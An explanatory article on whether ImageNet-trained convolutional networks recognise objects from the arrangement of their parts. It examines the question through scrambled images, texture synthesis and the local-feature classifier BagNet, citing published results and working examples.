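# Scrambled images that convolutional networks still classify correctly

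## The claim that networks assemble objects from parts, and how scrambling tests it

Convolutional networks are layered computer models that learn to label photographs from large sets of labelled examples. A common account is that they find edges, join the edges into parts, and join the parts into an object. Researchers have tested this account by scrambling pictures, which moves the parts out of place, and checking whether the network still labels them correctly.

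In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) divided a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small songbird, into a grid of equal squares (two by two, four by four or eight by eight) and rearranged the squares at random. They use the result to illustrate that a standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, can still label the scrambled bird correctly. The example comes from a much larger test, which used 27,343 photographs that this network and a differently trained copy of it had both labelled correctly when intact. The standard network correctly labelled 58.04% of the scrambled versions, averaged over the three grids, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among the thousand available labels.

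### What a convolutional network computes

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its first layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small grid of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and sets any negative total to zero. In symbols, the response of filter *k* at position (*i*, *j*) is

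h_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c))

where *x* is the image, *b_k* is the constant, and the sum runs over the rows *u*, columns *v* and colour channels *c* of the filter. The network then slides the same filter along and repeats the sum, which yields a map of where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights stay the same everywhere, a filter that responds to a beak in one corner will respond to the same beak in another.

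The next layer does the same to these maps, so its filters respond to combinations of the first layer's patterns. The network examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer and four more convolutional layers above it. Further layers take in all positions at once and produce a score for each class, called the logit, which a last step turns into a probability. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the error on the labelled examples.

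A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence its response. In Zeiler and Fergus's first layer, it is 7 by 7 pixels. The next step combines a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring responses, whose fields start two pixels apart, so its units cover 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels each way. Those units are four pixels apart, so a 3-by-3 filter over them would cover 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. In general, a layer with filters *k* units wide adds (*k* − 1) times the spacing, in image pixels, of the units below. Filters one unit wide add nothing, so designers can use them to keep receptive fields small. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, built five versions of one network that differed only in filter width, with final receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels. Their images were 224 pixels wide,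 so only the 227-pixel version had units that covered a whole image before the final averaging.

These sizes are upper limits. Farahat and colleagues point out that some pixels inside a receptive field may have no effect on the unit, depending on the weights. A unit whose field covers the whole bird also isn't necessarily sensitive to where the wing lies relative to the head. It might only add up evidence from the wing and the head.

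Some layers are followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small region and discards its position within that region. Zeiler and Fergus had to store those positions to run their network backwards, because they can't be recovered from the pooled output. In *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) explain that pooling makes higher layers invariant to small shifts of the image and saves computation. A single pooling step loses little information about position, because the pooled map still records roughly where each pattern was. Global average pooling, the final pooling step in ResNet-50 and many similar networks, loses far more. It averages each feature over all positions, so the class scores depend only on how strongly each feature occurred overall. The arrangement of parts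 can still affect the label, but only through features whose receptive fields span those parts.

Most of the networks in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version that Zeiler and Fergus used has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, in 1,000 categories. Many categories are narrow. Tabby cats and Siamese cats have separate labels, and Chen and colleagues count about 150 four-legged species. Fur and markings may help a network tell these animals apart, since many of them share a body plan.

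Researchers score ImageNet classifiers in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. For example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) reports 76.13% top-1 and 92.86% top-5 accuracy for the same ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. Experiments that compare networks with people often group the ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, boat and chair, where guessing is correct about 6% of the time. Percentages from these different scales can't be compared directly.

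### From edges to objects

The best-known version of the common account is in LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review of deep learning. In this account, edges in particular arrangements form motifs, motifs form parts, and later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts". Geirhos and colleagues, who quote this phrase from the review, call the account the shape hypothesis. Hierarchical assembly is a more exact name, because the account concerns how small pieces make up larger ones as well as the resulting shape.

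Much of the claim's appeal comes from pictures of what units respond to. Zeiler and Fergus chose a unit, set all other activity in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse to produce a pattern of pixels. They repeated this for the nine strongest responses of each randomly selected feature. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. One feature in layer 5 was an exception to this progression and responded to the grass behind the objects.

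Lee and colleagues found a similar hierarchy in a convolutional deep belief network, which is trained to model unlabeled images rather than classify them. Its first layer learned edges. When they trained the upper layers on pictures from a single category, such as faces or cars, the second layer learned parts and the third learned combinations of those parts.

Both studies show what excites a unit, which is weaker evidence that networks assemble objects from parts than it seems. Dogs in ImageNet photographs nearly always have their parts in the usual places. A unit that responds strongly to whole dogs may require a muzzle below two eyes, or it may require only enough fur and a nose somewhere in its receptive field, and intact photographs cannot distinguish the two cases. The architecture allows a filter to weight its inputs differently by position but does not force it to, so a network that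 uses the relations between an object's parts must have learned to do so.

### Three strengths of the claim

Hierarchical assembly can mean at least three things, and scrambling bears on them very differently.

The weak form of the claim is that networks build later features from simpler ones. This is close to a description of the architecture, since every layer computes its responses from the layer below. The visualisations support it well, and no scrambling experiment could refute it.

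The intermediate form adds that networks are sensitive to arrangement up to some size. A network might have a feature for an eye, which needs a dark disc inside a paler ring, and perhaps one for a bird's head, which needs the eye beside the beak. Beyond that size, the network would count the features it has found, regardless of their position. Researchers would have to measure the size at which arrangement stops mattering, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every network or every kind of object.

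The strong form of the claim holds that recognition requires the configuration of the whole object, meaning the positions of its parts relative to one another. A network should therefore no longer classify a bunting as a bunting if its tail is where its head belongs. People who say that networks recognise shapes often mean something like this.

The natural alternative to the strong form of this claim is that networks treat an image as a bag of local features. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) explains the idea by analogy with text. One can describe a document by counting how often each word in a vocabulary occurs, and these counts are often enough to identify the topic even though they leave out word order. A bag of local features likewise describes an image by how often each small visual feature occurs in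 it. Brendel and Bethge's BagNet classifier can use only this kind of evidence.

A network could also fall between the strong form and its rival, using configuration when it is available and still classifying images correctly when it is not. Whether a network uses configuration is therefore a separate question from whether it needs it.

### The logic of a graded test

In a graded-stimulus test, researchers alter a stimulus in steps, record the response at each step, and infer what a processing stage represents from where the response changes. Farahat and colleagues describe its use in brain research. Experimenters cut pictures into finer and finer grids, shuffled the pieces, and looked for brain areas whose activity declined as the scrambling increased. They took such a decline as a sign that the area was sensitive to the global configuration of objects. In computer vision, Parikh (2011)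 used jumbled images for a related purpose, to separate local from global information in a picture.

Suppose a classifier relies on the arrangement of features only within regions about 40 pixels wide. A two-by-two grid cuts a 224-pixel image into squares 112 pixels wide, which leaves about 62% of these regions intact. An eight-by-eight grid cuts it into squares 28 pixels wide, which leaves none intact. Accuracy should therefore hold up fairly well with the two-by-two grid and fall with the eight-by-eight grid. If the classifier needed the arrangement of the whole object, accuracy should already fall steeply with the two-by-two grid. If it counted features only a few pixels across, it should lose little accuracy even with the eight-by-eight grid.

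The test assumes that scrambling changes only the arrangement of the parts, which is hard to achieve with real images. Accuracy may fall because the network relied on the arrangement, but also because the cuts destroyed the parts or because the altered image contained patterns unlike anything in training. High accuracy after scrambling is easier to interpret, because it shows that the network did not need the arrangement to label those images. The network may still have detected the arrangement but had enough other evidence to classify the images without it.

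*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppresses one kind of information at a time and reports relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 40% has a relative accuracy of 50%. Chen and colleagues instead include only images that the network labelled correctly when intact. The two measures can give different figures on the same data, because relative accuracy also counts images that the network got wrong when intact and right when scrambled.

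### Four ways to scramble

Experimenters have used four main manipulations, which disturb different things.

| Method | Keeps | Loses | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture synthesis | Overall statistics of a network's features | Layout of the object and scene | The statistics belong to one particular network |
| Patch shuffling | Every pixel, and the arrangement inside each square | Positions of the squares relative to one another | Cuts run through parts and add straight edges |
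| Rearranged contours | Stretches of the object's outline | The outline as a whole | Silhouettes have no texture or colour to begin with |
| Feature scrambling | The image, and each local feature vector | Positions of the feature vectors | The test requires an additional trained network |

Texture synthesis makes a new image from the statistics of an old one. The method runs a photograph through a network and, for each pair of features in a layer, multiplies their responses at every position and sums the products:

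G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

Here *F_i*(*p*) is the response of feature *i* at position *p*. The sum measures how strongly two features occur together, but not where. An optimiser starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the new image has nearly the same sums as the photograph. The resulting texturised image keeps the photograph's features at roughly their original strengths but loses its layout.

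Brendel and Bethge chose texture synthesis because cutting up a picture changes the feature counts, since receptive fields overlap and some always straddle a cut. They regard the synthesis as close to a pure scramble for VGG-16, an older network with 16 layers. It is known to fail for ResNet and DenseNet networks, for reasons they say nobody fully understands, which limits how far the comparison extends. The test is also somewhat circular, since a network may do well on an image because an optimiser matched that image to the network's own features.

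Patch shuffling, the method behind the scrambled bunting, is far simpler and works for any classifier. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same three grids and say that shuffling keeps most of the texture and destroys most of the shape. They add that nobody can separate texture and shape perfectly, and that finer grids lose more of the original information, especially in small images. Burgert and colleagues treat a three-by-three grid as a test of global shape and a six-by-six grid as a test of local shape. When they applied the finer grid to 800 ImageNet photographs, their texture score stayed at 1.000 of its original value and their shape score, which compares edges and gradients, fell to 0.176. The scores run only from 0 to 1, so the texture score would fall if shuffling removed detail but could miss detail that it added.

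In a 224-pixel image, about 69% of all 33-by-33-pixel windows avoid every cut in a two-by-two grid, and 25% do in a four-by-four grid. None do in an eight-by-eight grid, because its squares are smaller than the windows. A finer grid therefore disrupts the parts as well as their arrangement. The coarsest grid leaves more of the arrangement intact, because a random reordering leaves one square in its original place on average, whatever the grid, and in a two-by-two grid one square is a quarter of the picture.

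Rearranging contours avoids cutting the image at arbitrary places. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) took silhouettes that the network VGG-19 had classified correctly by the top-5 criterion and scrambled them so that pieces of the outline remained but the overall shape did not. Plain silhouettes have no fur, feathers or colour inside them, so if the network gives a scrambled one the same label, surface texture cannot be the reason, and short stretches of contour are the likely evidence. However, silhouettes differ greatly from the photographs on which such networks train, so the method works only for objects that the network can recognise from a silhouette.

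Feature scrambling rearranges features inside the network and leaves the image unchanged. Farahat and colleagues devised it because shuffling an image also changes the shape of the parts and adds artificial high-contrast edges. They first train a base network with small receptive fields and then freeze it. At each position, its last layer gives a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the surrounding patch of the image. They move these vectors to other positions without changing their values, then pass them to a second network, which learns to name the object using filters that combine neighbouring vectors.

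The experimenter sets the size of the parts through the base network's receptive field. Training the second network on scrambled vectors shows how well it can classify without the normal arrangement. Training it on vectors in their proper places and scrambling them only at test time shows how much it has come to depend on that arrangement. Either result describes the two networks together, and applying it to an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50 requires further argument. Scrambling also does not fully separate parts from their positions where receptive fields overlap, because neighbouring vectors then describe some of the same pixels and may still contain information about which of them belong side by side.

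## BagNet, a classifier that ignores where features are

When an ordinary network labels a scrambled photograph correctly, it may have relied on small details or on larger pieces that the scrambling left intact. To avoid this ambiguity, Brendel and Bethge built BagNet, a network that cannot relate distant parts of an image to one another, and measured how many ImageNet photographs it labelled correctly. BagNet revives a method that was common before deep learning.

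### Visual words and their counts

*Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes how the older classifiers worked. They first described many small regions of an image with numbers. One popular method, SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform), divides a region into a four-by-four grid of cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. People designed these measurements by hand. Some systems used a detector to find regions with corners and blobs, while others took regions from a regular grid or at random.

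To build a vocabulary, the program grouped the descriptions from its training images into clusters of similar regions, called visual words. Given a new image, it assigned every region to the nearest cluster and counted the regions in each. A large image-search system might have 100,000 visual words and take 5,000 regions from an image, so at least 95% of the image's counts would be zero. For classification, another program learned from labelled images to predict an image's class from its counts.

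Some versions restored a little of the position information that the counts leave out. The spatial pyramid, for example, divides the image into quarters, divides each quarter again, and keeps separate counts for every division. The classifier can then weight blue regions at the top of a picture differently from blue regions at the bottom.

Brendel and Bethge report that bag-of-features models and their extensions reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Results from the 2012 ImageNet competition are consistent with this figure. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports that the winning convolutional network, AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, more than 10.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's, which puts the runner-up's accuracy just under 74%.

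If the final classifier is linear, it multiplies each count by a weight for the class and adds the results. A region then contributes the same amount whatever else is in the image, which makes the decision easy to trace. Brendel and Bethge kept this property but replaced the hand-designed descriptions with ones a deep network learns.

### From ResNet-50 to BagNet

BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field, replace most of the 3-by-3 filters.

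ResNet-50 arranges its layers in four stages of several blocks each. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses BagNet-33 in a system for diagnosing a muscle disease, lists the changes that turn ResNet-50 into BagNet-33. BagNet-33 replaces the opening 7-by-7 filter and max pooling with a 1-by-1 filter and a 3-by-3 filter. It then keeps one 3-by-3 filter in the first block of each stage and uses 1-by-1 filters in the remaining blocks.

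These changes account for the 33 pixels. The first 3-by-3 filter is 3 pixels wide. Each of the four later 3-by-3 filters, one per stage, widens the window by twice the spacing of the units below it. That spacing is 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, because the network halves the resolution as it goes, so the total width is 3 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 33. Leaving out the last 3-by-3 filter gives the 17-pixel window of the smaller BagNet-17, and leaving out the last two gives the 9-pixel window of BagNet-9.

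In the notes to their code, Brendel and Bethge explain that BagNet takes in the whole image like any other network, and that limiting its receptive fields has the same effect as splitting the image into patches. The 33-pixel windows start eight pixels apart, so neighbouring windows share most of their pixels. This fine spacing slows BagNet to about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

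For each window *p*, the network produces a feature vector *z_p* of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier turns this vector into a score for each class *c*:

s_c(p) = w_c · z_p + b_c

Here *w_c* is a list of 2,048 weights for the class, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and *b_c* is a constant. Laid out over the image, the scores for one class form a heatmap of where the evidence for that class lies. The class logit is the average over all *N* windows:

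L_c = (1/N) Σ_p s_c(p)

Training compares only the resulting class probabilities with the label of the photograph, and never tells the network what an individual window shows.

Suppose that someone moves the feature vectors to new positions, so that position *p* now holds the vector that used to be at position π(*p*). The new logit is

L′_c = (1/N) Σ_p s_c(π(p)) = L_c

because the sum contains the same *N* numbers in a different order. The argument requires the classifier to use the same weights at every position. If it had one set of weights for the top of the image and another for the bottom, as a spatial pyramid allows, moving a vector could change its score.

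The same holds for the last feature vectors of ResNet-50, which also ends with global average pooling, but those vectors can describe much larger regions. *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives the receptive field of ResNet-50 as 427 by 427 pixels, larger than the usual 224-pixel image, so a single vector can encode where a bird's head is relative to its tail. Each vector in BagNet-33 depends only on its own 33-by-33-pixel patch.

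### An example with four windows

The following invented example has four windows that don't overlap and two classes, flamingo and stork.

| Window | Score for flamingo | Score for stork |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 5 |
| Pink feathers | 5 | −2 |
| Leg | 2 | 2 |
| Water | −1 | −1 |
| Average (the logit) | 3 | 1 |

The two logits give flamingo a probability of about 88%. Putting the beak below the leg and the water above the feathers reorders the rows but doesn't change either average, so the classifier would output the same probability for a bird with its parts in impossible places.

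If a second beak replaces the water, the flamingo logit rises from 3 to 4.75, so the two-beaked bird is stronger evidence for flamingo than the normal one. Brendel and Bethge similarly point out that, for this kind of model, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

Other ways of combining the windows would also ignore their order. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019) tests BagNet variants on tiny objects in large images, comparing the average with the maximum, a smoothed maximum, and a weighted average whose weights depend on the features. With the maximum, a second beak identical to the first would not change the result. Of the four, only the plain average makes each window's contribution independent of the others, which allows BagNet's heatmaps to account for its decisions exactly.

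### How accurate it is

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet on ImageNet with a standard procedure. Geirhos and colleagues later published figures for all three versions of BagNet and for an ordinary ResNet-50. Their figures for the two larger versions are slightly lower than Brendel and Bethge's.

| Network | Share of a 224-pixel image in one window | Top-5 accuracy, Brendel and Bethge | Top-5 accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues |
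|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | no figure in the text | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.58% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | all of it | no figure in the text | 92.9% |

Random guessing would give 0.5%. Brendel and Bethge describe the 17-pixel result as equal to AlexNet's, but AlexNet's 15.3% error in the competition mentioned above would place it between BagNet-17 and BagNet-33.

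According to Geirhos and colleagues' figures, BagNet-33 misses 13.6% of the images and ResNet-50 misses 7.1%. BagNet-33 makes nearly twice as many errors, but the gap is only 6.5 percentage points, so most of these photographs can be labelled without any information about large-scale arrangement.

Widening the windows from 9 to 17 pixels adds 10.3 points, and widening them to 33 adds another 6.1. At every size, the windows together cover nearly the whole image, so wider windows mainly let the network combine details that are further apart. The arrangement of details over distances of 10 to 30 pixels therefore seems to matter a good deal, which fits the intermediate form of hierarchical assembly.

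However, shrinking the windows also reduces a network's capacity, because a 3-by-3 filter has nine times as many weights as a 1-by-1 filter with the same inputs. *Needles in Haystacks* compensates by using 2.5 times as many filters in its small-window networks. Without a similar correction on ImageNet, it is hard to say how much of the gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 comes from BagNet-33 ignoring how features are arranged.

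The result also depends on the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which makes texture useless for identifying the class but usually preserves the object's overall shape. When they trained and tested networks on these images, ResNet-50 reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy, BagNet-33 reached 48.9%, BagNet-17 reached 29.3% and BagNet-9 reached 10.0%. The gap between ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 was 30.1 points, up from 6.5 on the original images. Small windows are enough for most of ImageNet because ordinary photographs contain many small details that go with particular classes, and when those details are missing, a network benefits much more from using shape.

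### What the heatmaps contain

A high logit could come from a few windows with very large scores or from many windows with moderate ones. Brendel and Bethge tested how much the exact scores matter by binarising the heatmaps of BagNet-33. They set every window score below a threshold to zero and every score above it to one, then classified the images from the result. Each class score then depends only on how many windows pass the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 in the flamingo example, three windows pass for flamingo and two for stork, so flamingo still has the higher score.

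Top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the normal BagNet-33, but only for certain thresholds. The test makes BagNet similar to the older method of counting visual words, and shows that the size of each window's score adds fairly little to accuracy at those thresholds.

Brendel and Bethge also searched the ImageNet validation images for the windows that scored highest for a class. They searched images of that class and images of other classes separately, to see which details in the second group could mislead the network.

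BagNet's strongest evidence for the tench, a large freshwater fish, included fingers against a greenish background. Anglers like to be photographed holding their catch, so fingers are common in pictures with this label. The network had learned a real pattern in the photographs that has nothing to do with the shape of the fish. For book jackets, the highest-scoring windows contained lettering, and text on T-shirts and websites also produced high scores for that class. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers, and a flamingo's beak was easy to confuse with a stork's. The main cue for a bridegroom was the place where the suit meets the neck, which also appears in many other classes.

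BagNet's mistakes often make sense at this scale. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like the edge of a green apple. It labelled a photograph of a miniskirt as a book jacket because the picture contained prominent letters.

In the heatmaps that Brendel and Bethge show for ten randomly chosen images, however, most of the evidence lies along the outlines of objects or on distinctive features, including the eyes and legs of animals. The network largely ignored the forest behind a deer. The highest-scoring windows are also extreme cases, because they were selected for their scores. Since BagNet keeps most of its accuracy when all windows above a threshold count equally, the fingers probably contribute to many correct tench labels without being essential to each of them. The top windows alone don't show how often BagNet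 would recognise a tench without a hand in the picture.

### What BagNet can still detect

BagNet ignores the arrangement of features only when they are too far apart to fit in one window. It processes each window with a deep network that has about as many layers as ResNet-50, and this network can learn that an eye belongs next to a beak, or that a row of letters has a certain spacing. It can also register the shape of a whole object if the object is small enough in the photograph. For example, a bird 30 pixels long could fit inside one window of BagNet-33. In the analogy with text, BagNet counts short phrases rather than single words, so word order within a phrase still matters.

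A much shallower classifier helps show what this depth may contribute. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) took 2,048 random patches from training images and used them as a fixed vocabulary. For each patch of a new image, they recorded which 40% of the vocabulary patches were nearest. They then pooled these records over regions of the image and trained a classifier on the result, without learning the patch descriptions.

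With 6-pixel patches in images shrunk to 64 pixels, the method reached 54.3% top-5 accuracy with a linear classifier and 62.1% with one additional hidden layer. BagNet-9 reached 70.0%. A 6-pixel patch in a 64-pixel image covers as much of the scene as a 21-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, so BagNet-9 did better with windows less than half as wide. The shallow method also used some information about layout, because its final classifier weights neighbouring regions differently according to their relative positions. But BagNet had sharper images and learned all its features from the labels, so depth may not explain the whole difference. The shallow method's 62.1% is still a high score, given that it describes each patch by comparing it with randomly chosen ones.

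The permutation argument applies only to feature vectors that have already been computed. Cutting up and rearranging the image itself changes some of the vectors. For example, a window one square wide might move half a square at a time along a strip of four squares, A, B, C and D. It covers each of the four squares and each of the three joins between neighbors. If the strip is rearranged as C, A, D, B, the four whole squares still produce the same vectors, but the three joins are new, and each contains a seam between two pieces that were not side by side in the original.

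BagNet averages the scores of these new windows with the others, so its answer can change. A drop in its accuracy on shuffled squares would therefore not measure sensitivity to how the parts of a whole object are arranged. BagNet can be sensitive to that arrangement only if the object fits inside a window.

### Later classifiers built on local features

Later researchers have mostly used BagNet for its small windows or its traceable decisions. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses it to defend against adversarial patches, small patterns that an attacker places in an image to force a wrong label. A patch can change only the features whose windows overlap it, so a defence that masks suspicious features has fewer to deal with than in a network with large receptive fields.

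*Learning When and Where to Zoom with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tried to make BagNet faster by leaving out uninformative patches. A second network, the selector, receives a low-resolution copy of the whole image and chooses which patches BagNet processes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, BagNet classified 85.6% of images correctly using all 16 patches. After joint training with the selector, it classified 92.7% correctly using an average of 8.5 patches. The selector can use the arrangement of the whole scene to choose patches, so the gain does not show that local features alone can reach 92.7%.

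*CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) instead trains standard convolutional networks to assign each patch to the class of the image it came from. Its heatmaps therefore show the network's prediction for each patch, whereas a BagNet window only has to contribute usefully to the average. BagNet can use a window full of fingers as evidence for the tench label without having to classify the fingers alone as a fish.

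Researchers in medical imaging use BagNet because doctors may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. *This actually looks like that* combines BagNet with prototypes, learned examples of small features that the network compares with each window. The small windows tie each prototype to a definite place in the image. *SIC* (2025), which introduces another interpretable classifier and compares it with earlier ones, rates BagNet's heatmaps as faithful explanations of single decisions but finds no overall account of what the network has learned about a class. The prototypes provide such an account. *SIC* also describes BagNet as adding up the probabilities for each patch, whereas Brendel and Bethge average the logits. The difference matters because a single window with a very large logit can outweigh many others, while a probability cannot exceed one.

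Recent systems tend to add back wider context. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* combines its BagNet-33 with a second branch that extracts global features. *SAP-ViT* (2026) starts from a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information among them. Its class logit is a sum of one term per patch, much like BagNet's average of window scores, but by the time the network computes those terms, each patch's feature vector already contains information from other regions. A high term for one patch may therefore depend on what lies elsewhere in the scan, and moving the patches in the original image could change every term.

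## VGG-16 and deeper networks compared with BagNet

BagNet's accuracy shows that small local features are enough to label most ImageNet photographs. Ordinary networks can use much larger features, so they may work differently. Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with several such networks, including VGG-16, ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. They had no single measure of how similar two networks' decisions are, so they ran several tests. In one, they scrambled photographs by texture synthesis and gave them to VGG-16.

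### How texture synthesis discards position

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed the method with VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. The method describes each layer's response to an image with a Gram matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of features. Each entry is the sum introduced earlier, found by multiplying the two features' responses at each position and adding up the products.

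Suppose that a layer has only two features, one for fur and one for whiskers, and that the image has four positions.

| Position | Fur | Whiskers | Fur × whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fur–whiskers entry is 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7. The same sum for each feature with itself gives 29 for fur and 5 for whiskers. Reordering the four rows changes none of these sums, so the matrix records which features coincide but not where. If the whiskers at position 3 moved to position 4 and the fur stayed where it was, the fur–whiskers entry would rise from 7 to 11. The Gram matrix therefore keeps more information than BagNet's average, which depends only on how strongly each feature occurs overall.

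The optimiser that turns noise into a texturised image needs a measure of how far the image is from matching the photograph's Gram matrices. For layer *l*, the error is

E_l = (1 / 4N_l²M_l²) Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)²

where *N_l* is the number of features, *M_l* is the number of positions, *G* is the photograph's Gram matrix and *Ĝ* is that of the new image. A weighted sum of these errors gives the total. The optimiser works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the pixels to reduce it, and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The weighting of the layers is a matter of choice, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses a different one from Gatys and colleagues.

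When Gatys and colleagues matched only the lowest layer, the images looked much like noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth of VGG-19's five pooling layers produced natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, although very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes came out wrong. When they used an ordinary ImageNet photograph, the result kept the arrangement of details within small regions but lost the arrangement of the regions. Matching more layers made these regions larger.

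### VGG-16 on texturised images

VGG-16 labelled 90.1% of the original photographs correctly and 79.4% of the texturised versions. These appear to be top-5 figures, since VGG-19 scores 88.6% on that measure in tests by Gatys and colleagues. Brendel and Bethge conclude that VGG-16 relies on the statistics of local features and does not integrate global shape. The error rate roughly doubled, from 9.9% to 20.6%, so Geirhos and colleagues overstated the result when they later cited it as evidence that networks classify texturised images "perfectly well". Still, a network that needed the layout of the whole object should have done far worse.

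Gatys and colleagues had already found something similar without synthesising any images. They computed the Gram matrix of every ImageNet training photograph and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from it. With Gram matrices from the last pooling layer, the classifier reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, only 0.9 points below the full VGG-19, even though it could not treat a feature at the top of the picture differently from the same feature at the bottom. VGG-19 can do so because its final layers have separate weights for each position.

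However, by the receptive-field rule given earlier, a unit in VGG-19's last pooling layer covers a region 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image. A single feature could therefore respond to a whole dog with its head and legs in the right places, and the Gram matrix would preserve that response. The classifier also had more numbers to work with than the original network did, because the layer's 512 features form 131,328 distinct pairs (counting each feature paired with itself), while its ordinary output for one image has 25,088 numbers. The result shows that a classifier barely needs the positions of these features, but the features may still depend on how an object's parts are arranged.

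The texturised images have a milder version of the same problem. A unit in VGG-16's fourth pooling layer covers a region 100 pixels wide, three times the width of a BagNet-33 window. If the synthesis matched features up to that layer, as Gatys and colleagues' did, it could have preserved the layout of a face or a small animal. Gatys and colleagues count about 852,000 statistics up to this layer, whereas a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 numbers. Many of the statistics are redundant, since about 177,000 of them gave textures of nearly the same quality, but they constrain the image much more tightly than a list of feature counts would.

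The Gram matrix also preserves some information about absolute position. In one of Gatys and colleagues' examples, a yellow box near the bottom left corner of the original appeared near the same corner of the synthesised image. They traced this to features that respond only along the image's borders, possibly because VGG-19 surrounds the image with zeros before filtering it. The Gram matrix records which other features occur together with these border features.

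VGG-16 succeeds partly because the optimiser matched the images to VGG features. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, show how misleading such success can be. They adjusted noise until its activations at one stage of a network nearly equalled those for a natural image. The network gave both images the same label, as intended, but when they matched a late stage, people trying to recognise the adjusted images from 16 categories did little better than chance. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage images made with a standard ResNet-50, many of which looked like noise.

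Feather and colleagues matched the activations themselves at every position, so a close enough match guarantees the same label. Matching Gram matrices does not guarantee this, because the final layers of VGG-16 receive the features in new positions. The 79.4% is therefore evidence that those layers tolerate a change of layout. It is weaker evidence that the images still contain recognisable local features, because the optimiser may have produced patterns that activate VGG-16's filters but are uninformative to other networks. Testing a different network on the same images would help separate these possibilities.

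The comparison with people is also imprecise, because Brendel and Bethge write that texturising makes the task much harder for humans but don't give an accuracy. Their general claim is plausible, since Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, describe people as highly sensitive to how features are arranged in objects and scenes, though not in textures. How much accuracy people lose seems to depend on the statistics and the task. In *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, people performed at chance when identifying objects from images that matched simpler, low-level texture statistics. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* used statistics from a deep network and asked people to choose between two categories. People could tell some categories apart even in the simplest texturised images, and did best with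 natural objects, broad categories and colour images. Neither experiment used the same images and task as VGG-16, so neither provides a human accuracy that can be compared directly with the network's.

### Why the method fails for ResNet

The same test would be more informative on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169, but texture synthesis doesn't work with their features. Brendel and Bethge suggest this may be because distant parts of an image interact more strongly in deeper networks. If so, the failure would be evidence that these networks are less like BagNet.

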